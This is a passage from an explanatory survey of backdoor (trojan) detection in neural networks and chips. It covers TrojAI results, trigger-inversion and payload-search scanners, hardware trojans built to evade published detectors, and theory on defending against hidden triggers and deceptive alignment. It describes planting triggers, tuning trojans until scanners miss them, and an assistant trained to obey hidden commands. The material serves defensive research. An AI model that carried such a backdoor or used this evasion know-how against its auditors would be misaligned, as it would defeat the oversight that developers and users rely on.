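| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Rounds 10 and 13 both involved object detection, but the score of the classifier that used the weights themselves fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13. Round 10 had two network designs and one dataset, while round 13 had more designs and several datasets. Changing the training data also changes the weights, and a classifier trained on few examples may not be able to tell this from a trojan. The netlist classifiers had a similar problem with new host circuits.

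Results also varied among the malware-detection rounds. In the summary figures, the ROC-AUC was 0.99 in two rounds but only 0.72 in a third. The average cross-entropy in that third round was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 that a detector would have scored by giving a probability of 50% every time, so the detector must have given very high probabilities to some wrong answers.

Weight analysis also depends on whether the networks started from the same weights. The neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so networks that start from different random weights have no common order, and comparing them weight by weight makes little sense. On two sets of such networks from a 2022 competition, the second team's classifier scored only 0.54 and 0.44. When the team sorted the weights by value first, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90.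 But on one set of TrojAI models, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. The neurons in those models were probably already in matching order because the models shared a starting point.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large models. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, accuracy fell as the networks grew. A trojan has to change some weights noticeably in a small network, which has little spare capacity, but in a large one it can change many weights, each by less than the normal variation between models. The researchers caution that network design also affects the results, so size may not explain all of the decline.

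Larger models also give the classifier more numbers to process, so it needs more labelled examples, and each example costs more to make. Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models were large language models, but they took up a quarter of the storage. Each of the three language-model sets had at most 12 models for training detectors.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts with an output and searches for a small change to the input that produces it. Reese and colleagues write that this was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

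An early version was Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for image classifiers. It searches for a separate trigger for each class t. The trigger consists of a mask m, which says how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which says what to put there. Applied to an image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

on average over a set of clean images. The first term, L, is small when the network f assigns the altered image to class t. The second is the total size of the mask multiplied by λ, a number that sets how heavily to penalise large masks. The network's output changes smoothly with the pixels, so the program can calculate which way to adjust each value and improve the trigger step by step. A version described in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) takes up to 300 steps per class and sets λ to 0.02.

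A large enough patch can push a picture into almost any class. If someone has planted a trojan, a small patch should be enough for the attacker's chosen class, so Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small mask. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, it first finds the median mask size and how far each mask is from it. The median of these distances is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index is then

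(median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a trojan.

Suppose the masks for five classes are 20, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 5, so the index is about 10. If the smallest mask were 80 pixels, the index would still be 2.02, above the alarm threshold of 2, although 80 isn't unusually small. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that this threshold sometimes leads to very high false-alarm rates. Even if mask sizes followed a bell curve, about one in five clean networks with ten classes would have a mask small enough to trigger an alarm.

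The search can also be slow. If a trigger works only on one class of input, the inspector may have to try every pair of original and target classes, and a network with 100 classes has 9,900 such pairs. K-Arm, a method from a TrojAI team led by Purdue University, tests each candidate briefly and then concentrates on those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

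Speed mattered even more in object detection, where one picture can contain many objects. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model in round 10, but the limit was 10 minutes. The same team's ODSCAN searched only the most promising classes and objects, and finished in a few hundred seconds. Its ROC-AUC was 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13, where the classifier based on the weights performed close to chance.

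When a trojan responded only to a very specific pattern, ODSCAN often recovered just an approximation of the pattern, which worked 50 to 70% of the time. Patches that fool clean models can also work more than half the time, so the team also had to consider the network's confidence. A trojan that was itself unreliable would presumably be even harder to tell from an ordinary weakness, but it could still be dangerous. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Reese and colleagues review, showed that even trojans with a low success rate can make it much easier to get past a language model's safety training.

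Neural Cleanse also relies on the trigger being small, which isn't true of a filter that tints the whole picture. And it searches only images, while some trojans in models that take both pictures and text need a trigger in each, much like a chip trojan that needs two rare nets at once. A method called TIJO searches for both triggers together, and raised the ROC-AUC on such trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

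Some detectors look for a more general consequence of a trojan. In one reinforcement-learning round, agents had to cross a room without stepping in lava, and researchers measured how much each part of an agent's view influenced its next move. Seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to move towards it, but this influence was missing in a trojaned agent. A classifier trained on these measurements achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in that round and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in a second round with different environments. It was unusual for a method to transfer this easily. Reese and colleagues found that techniques developed for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

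### From classifiers to language models

A search for a text trigger can't adjust a word slightly, as an image search can adjust a pixel. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, gets around this by giving each unknown word in the trigger a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. PICCOLO rarely recovers the exact trigger, so it also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds, about half of them trojaned, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

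An inspector can try each of a text classifier's few possible outputs, but a language model can write almost anything, so the inspector may not know which output to look for. The BAIT method searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to give one fixed reply, each word of that reply strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to some ordinary prompts, then checks whether the model continues with near certainty regardless of the prompt.

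BAIT doesn't need to find the trigger, so splitting the trigger into two phrases gives an attacker little protection. Its developers tested it on 125 language models, including some with split triggers. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods that they had adapted to the task. BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round.

That round's secret test set had only 12 models. If six contained trojans, a detector that misses a third of trojans on average would still have a 9% chance of finding all six. The round also used the simple trojans described earlier, which paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. BAIT depends on that fixed response, and the testers later built trojans without one, such as the model that made up a relevant advertisement for each question.

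Reese and colleagues still consider language models an unsolved problem. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models have today.

### Probes that need a trigger

Researchers have reported very high scores for linear probes, which are much simpler than trigger inversion. A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The simple classifiers that TrojAI researchers trained on examples with a known trigger were linear probes.

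*LLM Forensics* (2026) also began with a known trigger. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switched from English to French or German when the trigger appeared. Features from sparse autoencoders could separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that recognised the trigger didn't always control the switch, so an auditor who removed one might leave the trojan working.

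*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a "sleeper agent" model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger. But the model still had to receive the trigger before the probes could detect anything, so such a probe could work as an alarm on a model in use but would give no signal to an auditor who never supplied the trigger.

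### Scanners from 2026

Ordinary malware scanners can find harmful code attached to a model file. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, a trojan in the weights is a learned behaviour and contains no such code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's attempt to build a scanner for these trojans. It uses the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

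1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings to collect a varied set of texts, some of which may be poisoned examples.
2. Find pieces of text that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate before some ordinary prompts and measure three possible signs of a trigger. The model may pay little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output may become more predictable, and its reply may differ sharply from its normal one. Keep the ten candidates with the strongest combination of signs.
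4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a working trigger.

The team tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models, 45 of which it had made itself. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

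Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried BAIT and ICLScan, a 2025 method that requires the user to know the payload. In their tests, neither did as well as its developers had claimed. The table shows detection rates for models with the fixed sentence.

| Model | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
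| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have tested it on slightly different sets of models. They also developed their own scanner for the kind of trojan in this test, which could have given it an advantage.

Many of the language models responded to part of the trigger or to a slightly different one, so an inspector may need to find only something close to the real trigger. This makes the search easier than in a chip, where every wire in a trigger must have the right value. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

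A theoretical analysis by Indiana University researchers in TrojAI suggests another benefit. A trojan that also responds to near misses is active on more inputs, which tends to make the trojaned model differ more from a clean one.

Microsoft's scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the exact payload, but the user needs some idea of what to measure in the final test. The researchers used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and other kinds of harm would need other scores. They tested mainly fixed phrases as triggers, not triggers that depend on meaning or context. An attacker might also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

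*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether this kind of memorisation reveals a trigger based on meaning. Its model had a trojan that activated when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of the 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan, a question about a Harry Potter book that wouldn't have activated it. This suggests that unprompted text may reveal little about a trigger with no fixed wording to memorise, though the paper didn't test Microsoft's full scanner and proposes a competing method.

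*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour but not its trigger. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the behaviour, then compared these changes with labelled autoencoder features to work out what the trigger meant. This worked on simple trojans they had built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

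## What happens when the person hiding something knows how the search is done?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on trojans not designed to escape them. A real attacker can read the same papers as the inspector and often run the same software. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers published three methods for finding malicious logic in chip designs. By the end of 2014, researchers, including some of the methods' inventors, had built trojans that escaped all three.

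### Looking for unused circuits

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, considered a dishonest employee or supplier who adds a malicious circuit to a design before its final tests. They assumed the attacker has to keep this circuit from affecting the chip's outputs during those tests, or the testers would notice. Any logic that makes no difference in any test is therefore suspicious.

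The team's method, unused circuit identification (UCI), lists every pair of signals (s, t) in which data can flow from s to t, then runs the usual tests. If t equals s throughout the tests, a plain wire could have replaced the logic between them, and UCI flags that logic. UCI compares signals rather than checking which lines of the design's code run during testing, because an attacker can write malicious logic in which every line runs and the trigger still never occurs.

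Some flagged circuits will be legitimate ones that the tests happened not to use. BlueChip, the system that Hicks and colleagues built around UCI, disconnects every flagged circuit, so nobody has to separate the legitimate ones from the trojans. It also adds a check that detects when a disconnected circuit would have made a difference. When that happens, the processor hands over to trusted software, which works out what the current instruction should do and gets the same result by other means. A false alarm therefore slows the processor a little but doesn't break it. In tests on an open-source processor called Leon3, BlueChip blocked all three trojans the team had built, although after one of them the processor couldn't resume normal work.

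A year later, in *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) built a trojan that UCI didn't flag in the same processor. Two of UCI's inventors were on the team. The new trojan gave an ordinary program full control of the processor, as one of the blocked trojans had done. UCI's assumption failed because malicious logic can make a difference in harmless tests and still misbehave only when the trigger occurs. The researchers found 2,317 small circuits with this property. They also tried several repairs to UCI, including one its inventors had suggested, but none worked.

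They also noticed that UCI becomes easier to defeat the more thoroughly engineers test a chip. UCI starts by flagging every pair of signals and clears a pair as soon as one test gives the two signals different values, so extra tests can only remove flags. This reduces false alarms on clean logic, but it also gives malicious logic more chances to be cleared. Extra tests might fire the trigger by accident, but an attacker can make that very unlikely.

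Sturton and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a complete specification. Without one, it isn't clear what "malicious" means. UCI's only description of correct behaviour is a set of test results, and no set of tests can cover everything a processor might do. They suggest writing full specifications for small, security-critical parts and proving mathematically that the circuits meet them. Doing this for the logic that grants programs full control would have exposed their trojan, even if the rest of the processor was never verified.

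### VeriTrust, FANCI and DeTrust

Two detectors from 2013 use different criteria, but *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) explains that both look for the inputs an attacker uses as a trigger.

VeriTrust assumes that trigger inputs do not affect the chip's normal operation. It records which combinations of signals occur during testing and treats the rest as irrelevant. It then flags any input that the circuit would no longer need.

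FANCI assumes that a trigger input hardly ever influences the output, and it doesn't need any tests. For each input to a block of logic, it calculates

control value = (combinations in which flipping this input changes the output) / (all combinations).

Zhang and colleagues give an example with four inputs, two of which form a trigger. Flipping one trigger input changes the output in 2 of the 16 combinations, so its control value is 0.125. The two ordinary inputs have control values of 0.375 and 0.625. The gap is much wider for a realistic trigger. If 32 wires must all be 1, flipping one of them matters only when the other 31 are already 1, so its control value is at most one in 2³¹, or about one in two billion. FANCI takes the mean or median of the control values for each signal and flags the signal if the result is below a cut-off.

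FANCI and VeriTrust both flagged every trojan in the Trust-Hub collection. Zhang and colleagues, who had developed VeriTrust, then built a trojan that passed ordinary tests and escaped both detectors. The detectors failed because a trigger can work without appearing redundant in VeriTrust's analysis or weak in FANCI's.

The perfect benchmark scores had not revealed this. Many Trust-Hub trojans are so easy to find that an inspector can catch them by flagging lines of code that never run, the approach that Hicks and colleagues had rejected as too weak. *A red team/blue team assessment of functional analysis methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014), a study led by one of FANCI's developers, also warned that testing on benchmarks and published attacks isn't always equivalent to facing an attacker who can adapt.

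An attacker can make a trojan hard to find without making it look completely normal. FANCI's user can always raise the cut-off until it catches the trojan, but it will then flag many harmless wires too, and someone has to examine each of them. Once a trojan scores about the same as ordinary logic, there are probably too many false alarms for the inspector to check.

FANCI needs no tests, so its user doesn't have to trust the people who write them. But an attacker also doesn't have to guess what the tests will be, and can run FANCI on a trojan and keep changing the design until FANCI no longer flags it. Someone could do the same with any published scanner that needs only a neural network's weights.

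Zhang and colleagues describe ways to strengthen both detectors. These would make a trojan harder to design, but they require a lot of computation and don't solve the problem. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter standard in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection*. They argue that a detector should miss almost none of the trojans in an enormous, clearly defined class, rather than just have a low miss rate on a short list of known trojans, because new trojans keep getting past existing countermeasures. An attacker would then have to find a trojan outside the class, so the detector's developers would still need to show that the class includes the attacks that matter.

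### A hidden change that became visible

Defenders sometimes regain the advantage. In 2013, Becker and colleagues described a trojan that changes only the dopants in some transistors. It adds no gates or wires, so the chip's visible layout matches that of a clean chip. They assumed that an inspector with a microscope wouldn't see the difference. In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could distinguish the types of dopant in a test chip. This takes more work than usual because the inspector has to image a deeper layer.

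Checking for altered dopants is harder to evade than UCI or FANCI. A dopant trojan works only because its dopants are different, so an attacker who removes the difference also removes the trojan. UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI relied on signs that were common in known trojans but that a trojan could work without.

Even so, Sugawara and colleagues examined a test chip, and such changes remain hard to find in a large processor.

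### Leaving no room for a trojan

*Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) describes how designers can also try to leave a dishonest factory no room for a trojan. In a tightly packed layout, an attacker finds few empty spots for new gates and few free routes for the wires to connect them. But tight packing makes a chip harder to design well, and it isn't enough on its own, because an attacker could rearrange the layout just enough to make room for the trojan.

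Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested such defences in a contest. 23 chip designers in four teams competed to harden realistic layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process. Three attackers kept trying new trojans and new ways to insert them. The contest was meant to match real production, so hardened layouts had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule. Neither side could use the filler and spare cells that had allowed trivial attacks and defences in earlier work. Even highly optimised layouts had at least some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

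The defenders outnumbered the attackers almost eight to one, but they had to close every gap because an attacker needed only one. The hardening may still have made attacks slower or more expensive. The contest also tested whether attackers could insert trojans, not whether they could hide them from an inspector who later compares the finished chip with the layout file.

Knechtel and colleagues published the layouts, the trojans and both sides' methods, so other researchers can test new defences against attacks that experts developed to beat strong defences.

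### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can in some cases plant a trojan in a neural network that no feasible inspection could detect, even with full access to the network. Two papers from 2024 therefore give the defender a different task.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender sees a network and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger, rather than judge the network on its own. A monitor on a deployed model would face the same task with each request.

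They define this as a game about a class F of functions, each of which answers yes or no to any string of n bits:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\*, using those probabilities.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
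4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender can study the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs, then has to say which case it is.

The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so the confidence must be above 50% to be meaningful.

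The trigger is picked at random after the attacker has chosen f, and this order matters. Suppose every function in the class returns yes for exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could choose an original function that returns yes only for the trigger, and an altered one that returns yes only for some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a function with one random "yes" and an apparently unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was. The attacker would have inserted the trojan by removing a special case that was already in the original function.

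### How complicated the functions are

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of functions that output yes only for numbers above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. These functions can produce either answer for a single number, but none of them can output yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. A more flexible class has a higher VC dimension.

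If the VC dimension is d, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by a number that stays between two fixed limits. The defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

Otherwise, the attacker wins. Given d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, the attacker can start with a random pattern and reverse the answer on the trigger. This changes the answer on only one of the d inputs, and the result is also a random pattern, so the defender can't tell that anything was changed.

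When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use a majority vote. They collect the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and use this sample to predict the answer on the suspect input. The chance that a sample includes any altered answer is at most about one in five, so most samples contain information only about the original function. The defender repeats the prediction with many fresh samples and takes the majority result. If it differs from the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input.

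The proof implies a confidence of about 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. With d at 1,000 and ε at one in a million, that is 98.5%. But a neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. If d were a billion, ε could be at most one in a trillion for the same confidence.

A rarer trojan is easier to defend against in this game, unlike in ordinary testing. The defender already has the suspect input, and if the attacker changed very few of the function's outputs, almost all the others show how the original function behaved.

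### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do efficiently, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If a program can efficiently learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

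A defendable class isn't always learnable. The researchers use random functions to construct one that isn't, though they describe the example as somewhat contrived. Nobody had found a natural example when they wrote the paper, but they suggest shallow logic circuits as a candidate.

If certain cryptographic tools exist, including a strong way to scramble a circuit without changing what it does, no efficient defender can detect a hidden mechanism in general logic circuits noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger. A large enough neural network can imitate any such circuit, so we can't expect an efficient method that works on every possible network.

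Decision trees are easier. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. A leaf's depth is the number of bits checked on the way to it. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ. Suppose that the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and that the attacker can change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and a leaf at depth b in the altered one. These leaves give different answers, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both, which is at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. Therefore, a + b must be at least 40.

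In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep. The trigger was random when the attacker chose the original tree, so a is almost certainly below 20 and b above it. The defender only has to count the questions on the suspect input's path through the tree and raise the alarm if there are 20 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its output instead of learning a replacement. It works because the trigger has to use a part of the tree that random inputs almost never reach, which amounts to a rare mechanism.

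Other kinds of function needn't have such a rarely active part. Christiano and colleagues describe a logic formula that differs from a clean one on a single input. On random inputs, each of its gates receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so an inspector looking for rare activity would find none. The same function can be written so that one part is active for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Whether a trojan has a rare mechanism can therefore depend on how its function is written as well as on what the function does. UCI failed for a similar reason, since no part of the malicious logic had to be idle during tests. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before inspecting it, but they don't have a general way to do so.

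### Removing a trojan without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) try to make a trojan harmless without checking whether there is one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping round after 99, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 7 + 5, you pick a random number, say 38. You then ask the program for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which wraps round to 67. Finally you ask for 45 + 67, which wraps round to 12. You never ask for 7 + 5 directly, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that question wrong. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. If you repeat this with different random numbers,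 the most common result will very probably be right.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to trained models. The model has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few labelled examples, and the user has to know that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. The attacker may control the model completely, but not the data or the correct answers. The goal is to produce essentially the same cleaned-up answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing a malicious one.

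Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of n measurements, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at a particular point. The method picks two other points on a straight line with it, each of which looks like an ordinary random input. It extrapolates from the model's answers at those two points to predict the correct answer at the original one, then repeats this with other pairs and takes the median prediction. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples except to check accuracy, whereas fitting a new linear function takes a number of examples that grows with n.

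The drawback is lower accuracy. When there are many measurements, the random points tend to be far from the point of interest, so small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of measurements, n. A refined version reduces this growth to about n⁰·⁹ if the noise in the correct answers isn't malicious. For polynomials of degree d, the errors grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for 100 measurements and degree 2, ignoring constants.

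For another group of functions, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, the researchers can produce a whole clean model. For some of these, this is faster than training a new one.

Randomised smoothing, a common defence against small malicious changes to an input, also combines several of the model's answers. But it uses answers for inputs very close to the original, and an attacker who controls the model can corrupt all of those answers without noticeably reducing average accuracy. The new method mostly uses answers for distant inputs that the attacker can't corrupt without making the model visibly worse.

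### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose which input to corrupt, as a real attacker usually would, but they have to assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Nobody knows whether the tasks we give large neural networks have such a pattern. The researchers have no general description of which patterns would be enough, and many requests to a language model have no single correct answer.

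Christiano and colleagues need no such pattern, but they assume a random trigger. They acknowledge that this limits their analogy with deceptive alignment, because in ordinary training nobody draws a trigger at random after choosing a clean model, and any harmful behaviour comes from the network's design and training data. The vote may work only because the trigger is random. It also relies on learning, and a similar learning process would have produced the harmful behaviour. They think a mechanistic defence would transfer better, because it could search for the part of the network that detects when training has ended, but they have few examples of such defences.

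The negative results show that some networks are impossible to check efficiently, but they don't establish how often training produces one. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambled circuit used in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. Experiments are needed to determine whether training conceals a mechanism as effectively as an attacker would.

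An auditor may also have information that the defender in the game lacks. In the proof about circuits, the defender could easily recognise the trigger if they had the secret key the attacker used to build the altered function. A developer auditing its own model has the training data and a full record of training, which might serve a similar purpose. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender gets this kind of information, to see whether an efficient defence becomes possible.

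## What can an auditor do with a network but not with a chip or a program, and the reverse?

Suppose an attacker wants a device to run hidden commands whenever it receives the number 224. The attacker could build this trigger from a few logic gates, write it as a few lines of code or train it into a neural network. An auditor would see something different in each case.

### One trigger in three forms

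In binary, 224 is 11100000. A circuit can recognise it by inverting the five wires that should carry 0 and feeding all eight signals into AND gates. One more gate delivers the payload. A random byte is 224 one time in 256, so a careful attacker would use more wires. But an auditor with the netlist can see every gate and work out from the connections exactly when the trigger outputs 1.

The code version is a seven-line change that Grabowski and colleagues made to the network program dnsmasq. It looks for option 224 in an incoming message, copies the option's contents and runs them as a system command. Someone with the source code can read the trigger, the payload and the path between them. The number 224 can also survive compilation. The researchers show a close variant in compiled form, where one instruction contains 224 as e0, its value in base 16, and a later instruction calls the function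 that runs commands.

In the network version, the attacker could train an AI assistant to obey any command that comes with the number 224. Training would change a large share of the assistant's weights, most of them only slightly. An auditor who opened the weights file would find billions of ordinary-looking numbers, none of which would be the trigger.

### What the network's auditor can do

An auditor can record the output of every neuron in a network, rerun the same input and get the same results to within small rounding differences, and run each experiment on a fresh copy. A debugger gives an auditor much the same access to a program. On a finished chip, the auditor can't reach most of the internal wires, and imaging them in detail can destroy the chip.

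Reese and colleagues used this access to find where in a language model a trojan becomes visible. Using the known triggers, they trained a separate linear probe on the output of every layer in 40 models with 32 layers each. They added the trigger's last word to the clean texts too, so that the probes could not succeed by recognising that word alone. At the input, the probes did no better than guessing. Their scores rose over the first few layers, and most levelled off after the fourth, presumably because the model needs those layers to combine the trigger's words.

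The trace depended heavily on how the testers had trained the trojan. The best probe's ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 when the attacker's reply always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text.

Networks also have gradients, which most programs and chips lack. A gradient shows how much the output would change after a small change to an input or a weight. In dnsmasq, option 223 does nothing and option 224 runs a command, so someone trying the options one by one has no sign that they are getting close. A network's output usually changes smoothly, which makes trigger inversion possible.

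Gradients can also show which parts of an input influenced a decision most. A trojaned network often gives the trigger far more weight than anything else in the input. In TrojAI's round on networks that detect malicious PDF files, a team from Boston University trained a classifier to recognise this pattern, and its ROC-AUC reached 0.99. The team warns that the method may not work for tasks such as object detection, where triggers usually don't stand out so clearly.

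An auditor can switch off any neuron in a network and run the rest. This usually makes the network only a little less accurate, whereas deleting a random line from a program often stops it from working. The auditor can therefore try thousands of removals and see what each one changes.

| | Chip | Program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values | Mostly hidden after manufacture | Readable with a debugger | All readable |
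| Copies | Cost money and vary slightly | Nearly free | Nearly free |
| Gradients | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Running it without one part | In simulation, with the netlist | Often breaks it | Usually a gradual loss |
| Stated purpose for each part | Often | Often | No |
| Unit to inspect | Gate or wire | Line or instruction | No agreed unit |
| Trusted reference | Sometimes | Often an earlier version | Sometimes an earlier model |

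### What the network lacks

An auditor who finds the seven lines in dnsmasq can ask what they are for. Option 224 is undocumented, and no legitimate feature needs to run its contents as a command. Nobody decided what each neuron in a network should do, so an auditor can't ask the same question about a neuron. The developers may have specified how the whole model should behave, but an auditor can't tell from that which parts don't belong.

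The boundaries between parts aren't stable either. Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the network's results unchanged, and so does doubling a neuron's output while halving the weights applied to it. Two files can therefore look very different but contain the same network with the same trojan.

Superposition causes a deeper problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as the compression of many features into a limited number of dimensions. A feature is something the network represents, such as "this text is about music". A network doesn't need a separate neuron for each feature, because it can represent a feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons.

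Two neurons, for instance, can represent three features if the features are the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if the layer sets negative values to zero, only the correct feature remains. If the first two features are present together, each has a reading of only 0.5, so the signal is weaker. Packing features this way works best when they rarely occur together, so a trigger that almost never occurs is easy to fit in.

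A layer of 4,096 neurons can hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference, because two random directions in it typically overlap by only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

An inspector who examines every gate of a chip once has looked at every gate of the trojan, even if some of them looked harmless. Examining every neuron of a network once gives no such assurance, because the pattern for "224" could be spread thinly over hundreds of neurons that each respond mostly to other things. Checking every pair of neurons would take about 8.4 million checks for this one layer, and a feature can involve far more than two neurons.

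Developers use sparse autoencoders to try to turn these patterns into a list that people can inspect. But they train the autoencoders to reproduce the model's activity accurately on average, and leaving out a feature that is active on one word in a million adds only a millionth as much to the average error as leaving out an equally strong feature that is always active. Training therefore does little to make the autoencoder include the rare feature.

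### Comparing a model with its ancestor

An auditor can avoid some of this work by looking only at what has changed. Many models are public base models that someone has trained further (fine-tuned), and an auditor can compare the two versions, which is called model diffing.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They planted five trojans, one of them in two versions. One trojan made the model bring up whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger "«DEPLOY-7»" and in none of its answers to prompts without it.

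Their best method compares weights and doesn't need to run the suspect model:

1. Take each matrix that writes results into the model's internal state, and subtract the base model's version from the suspect's. Call the difference ΔW.
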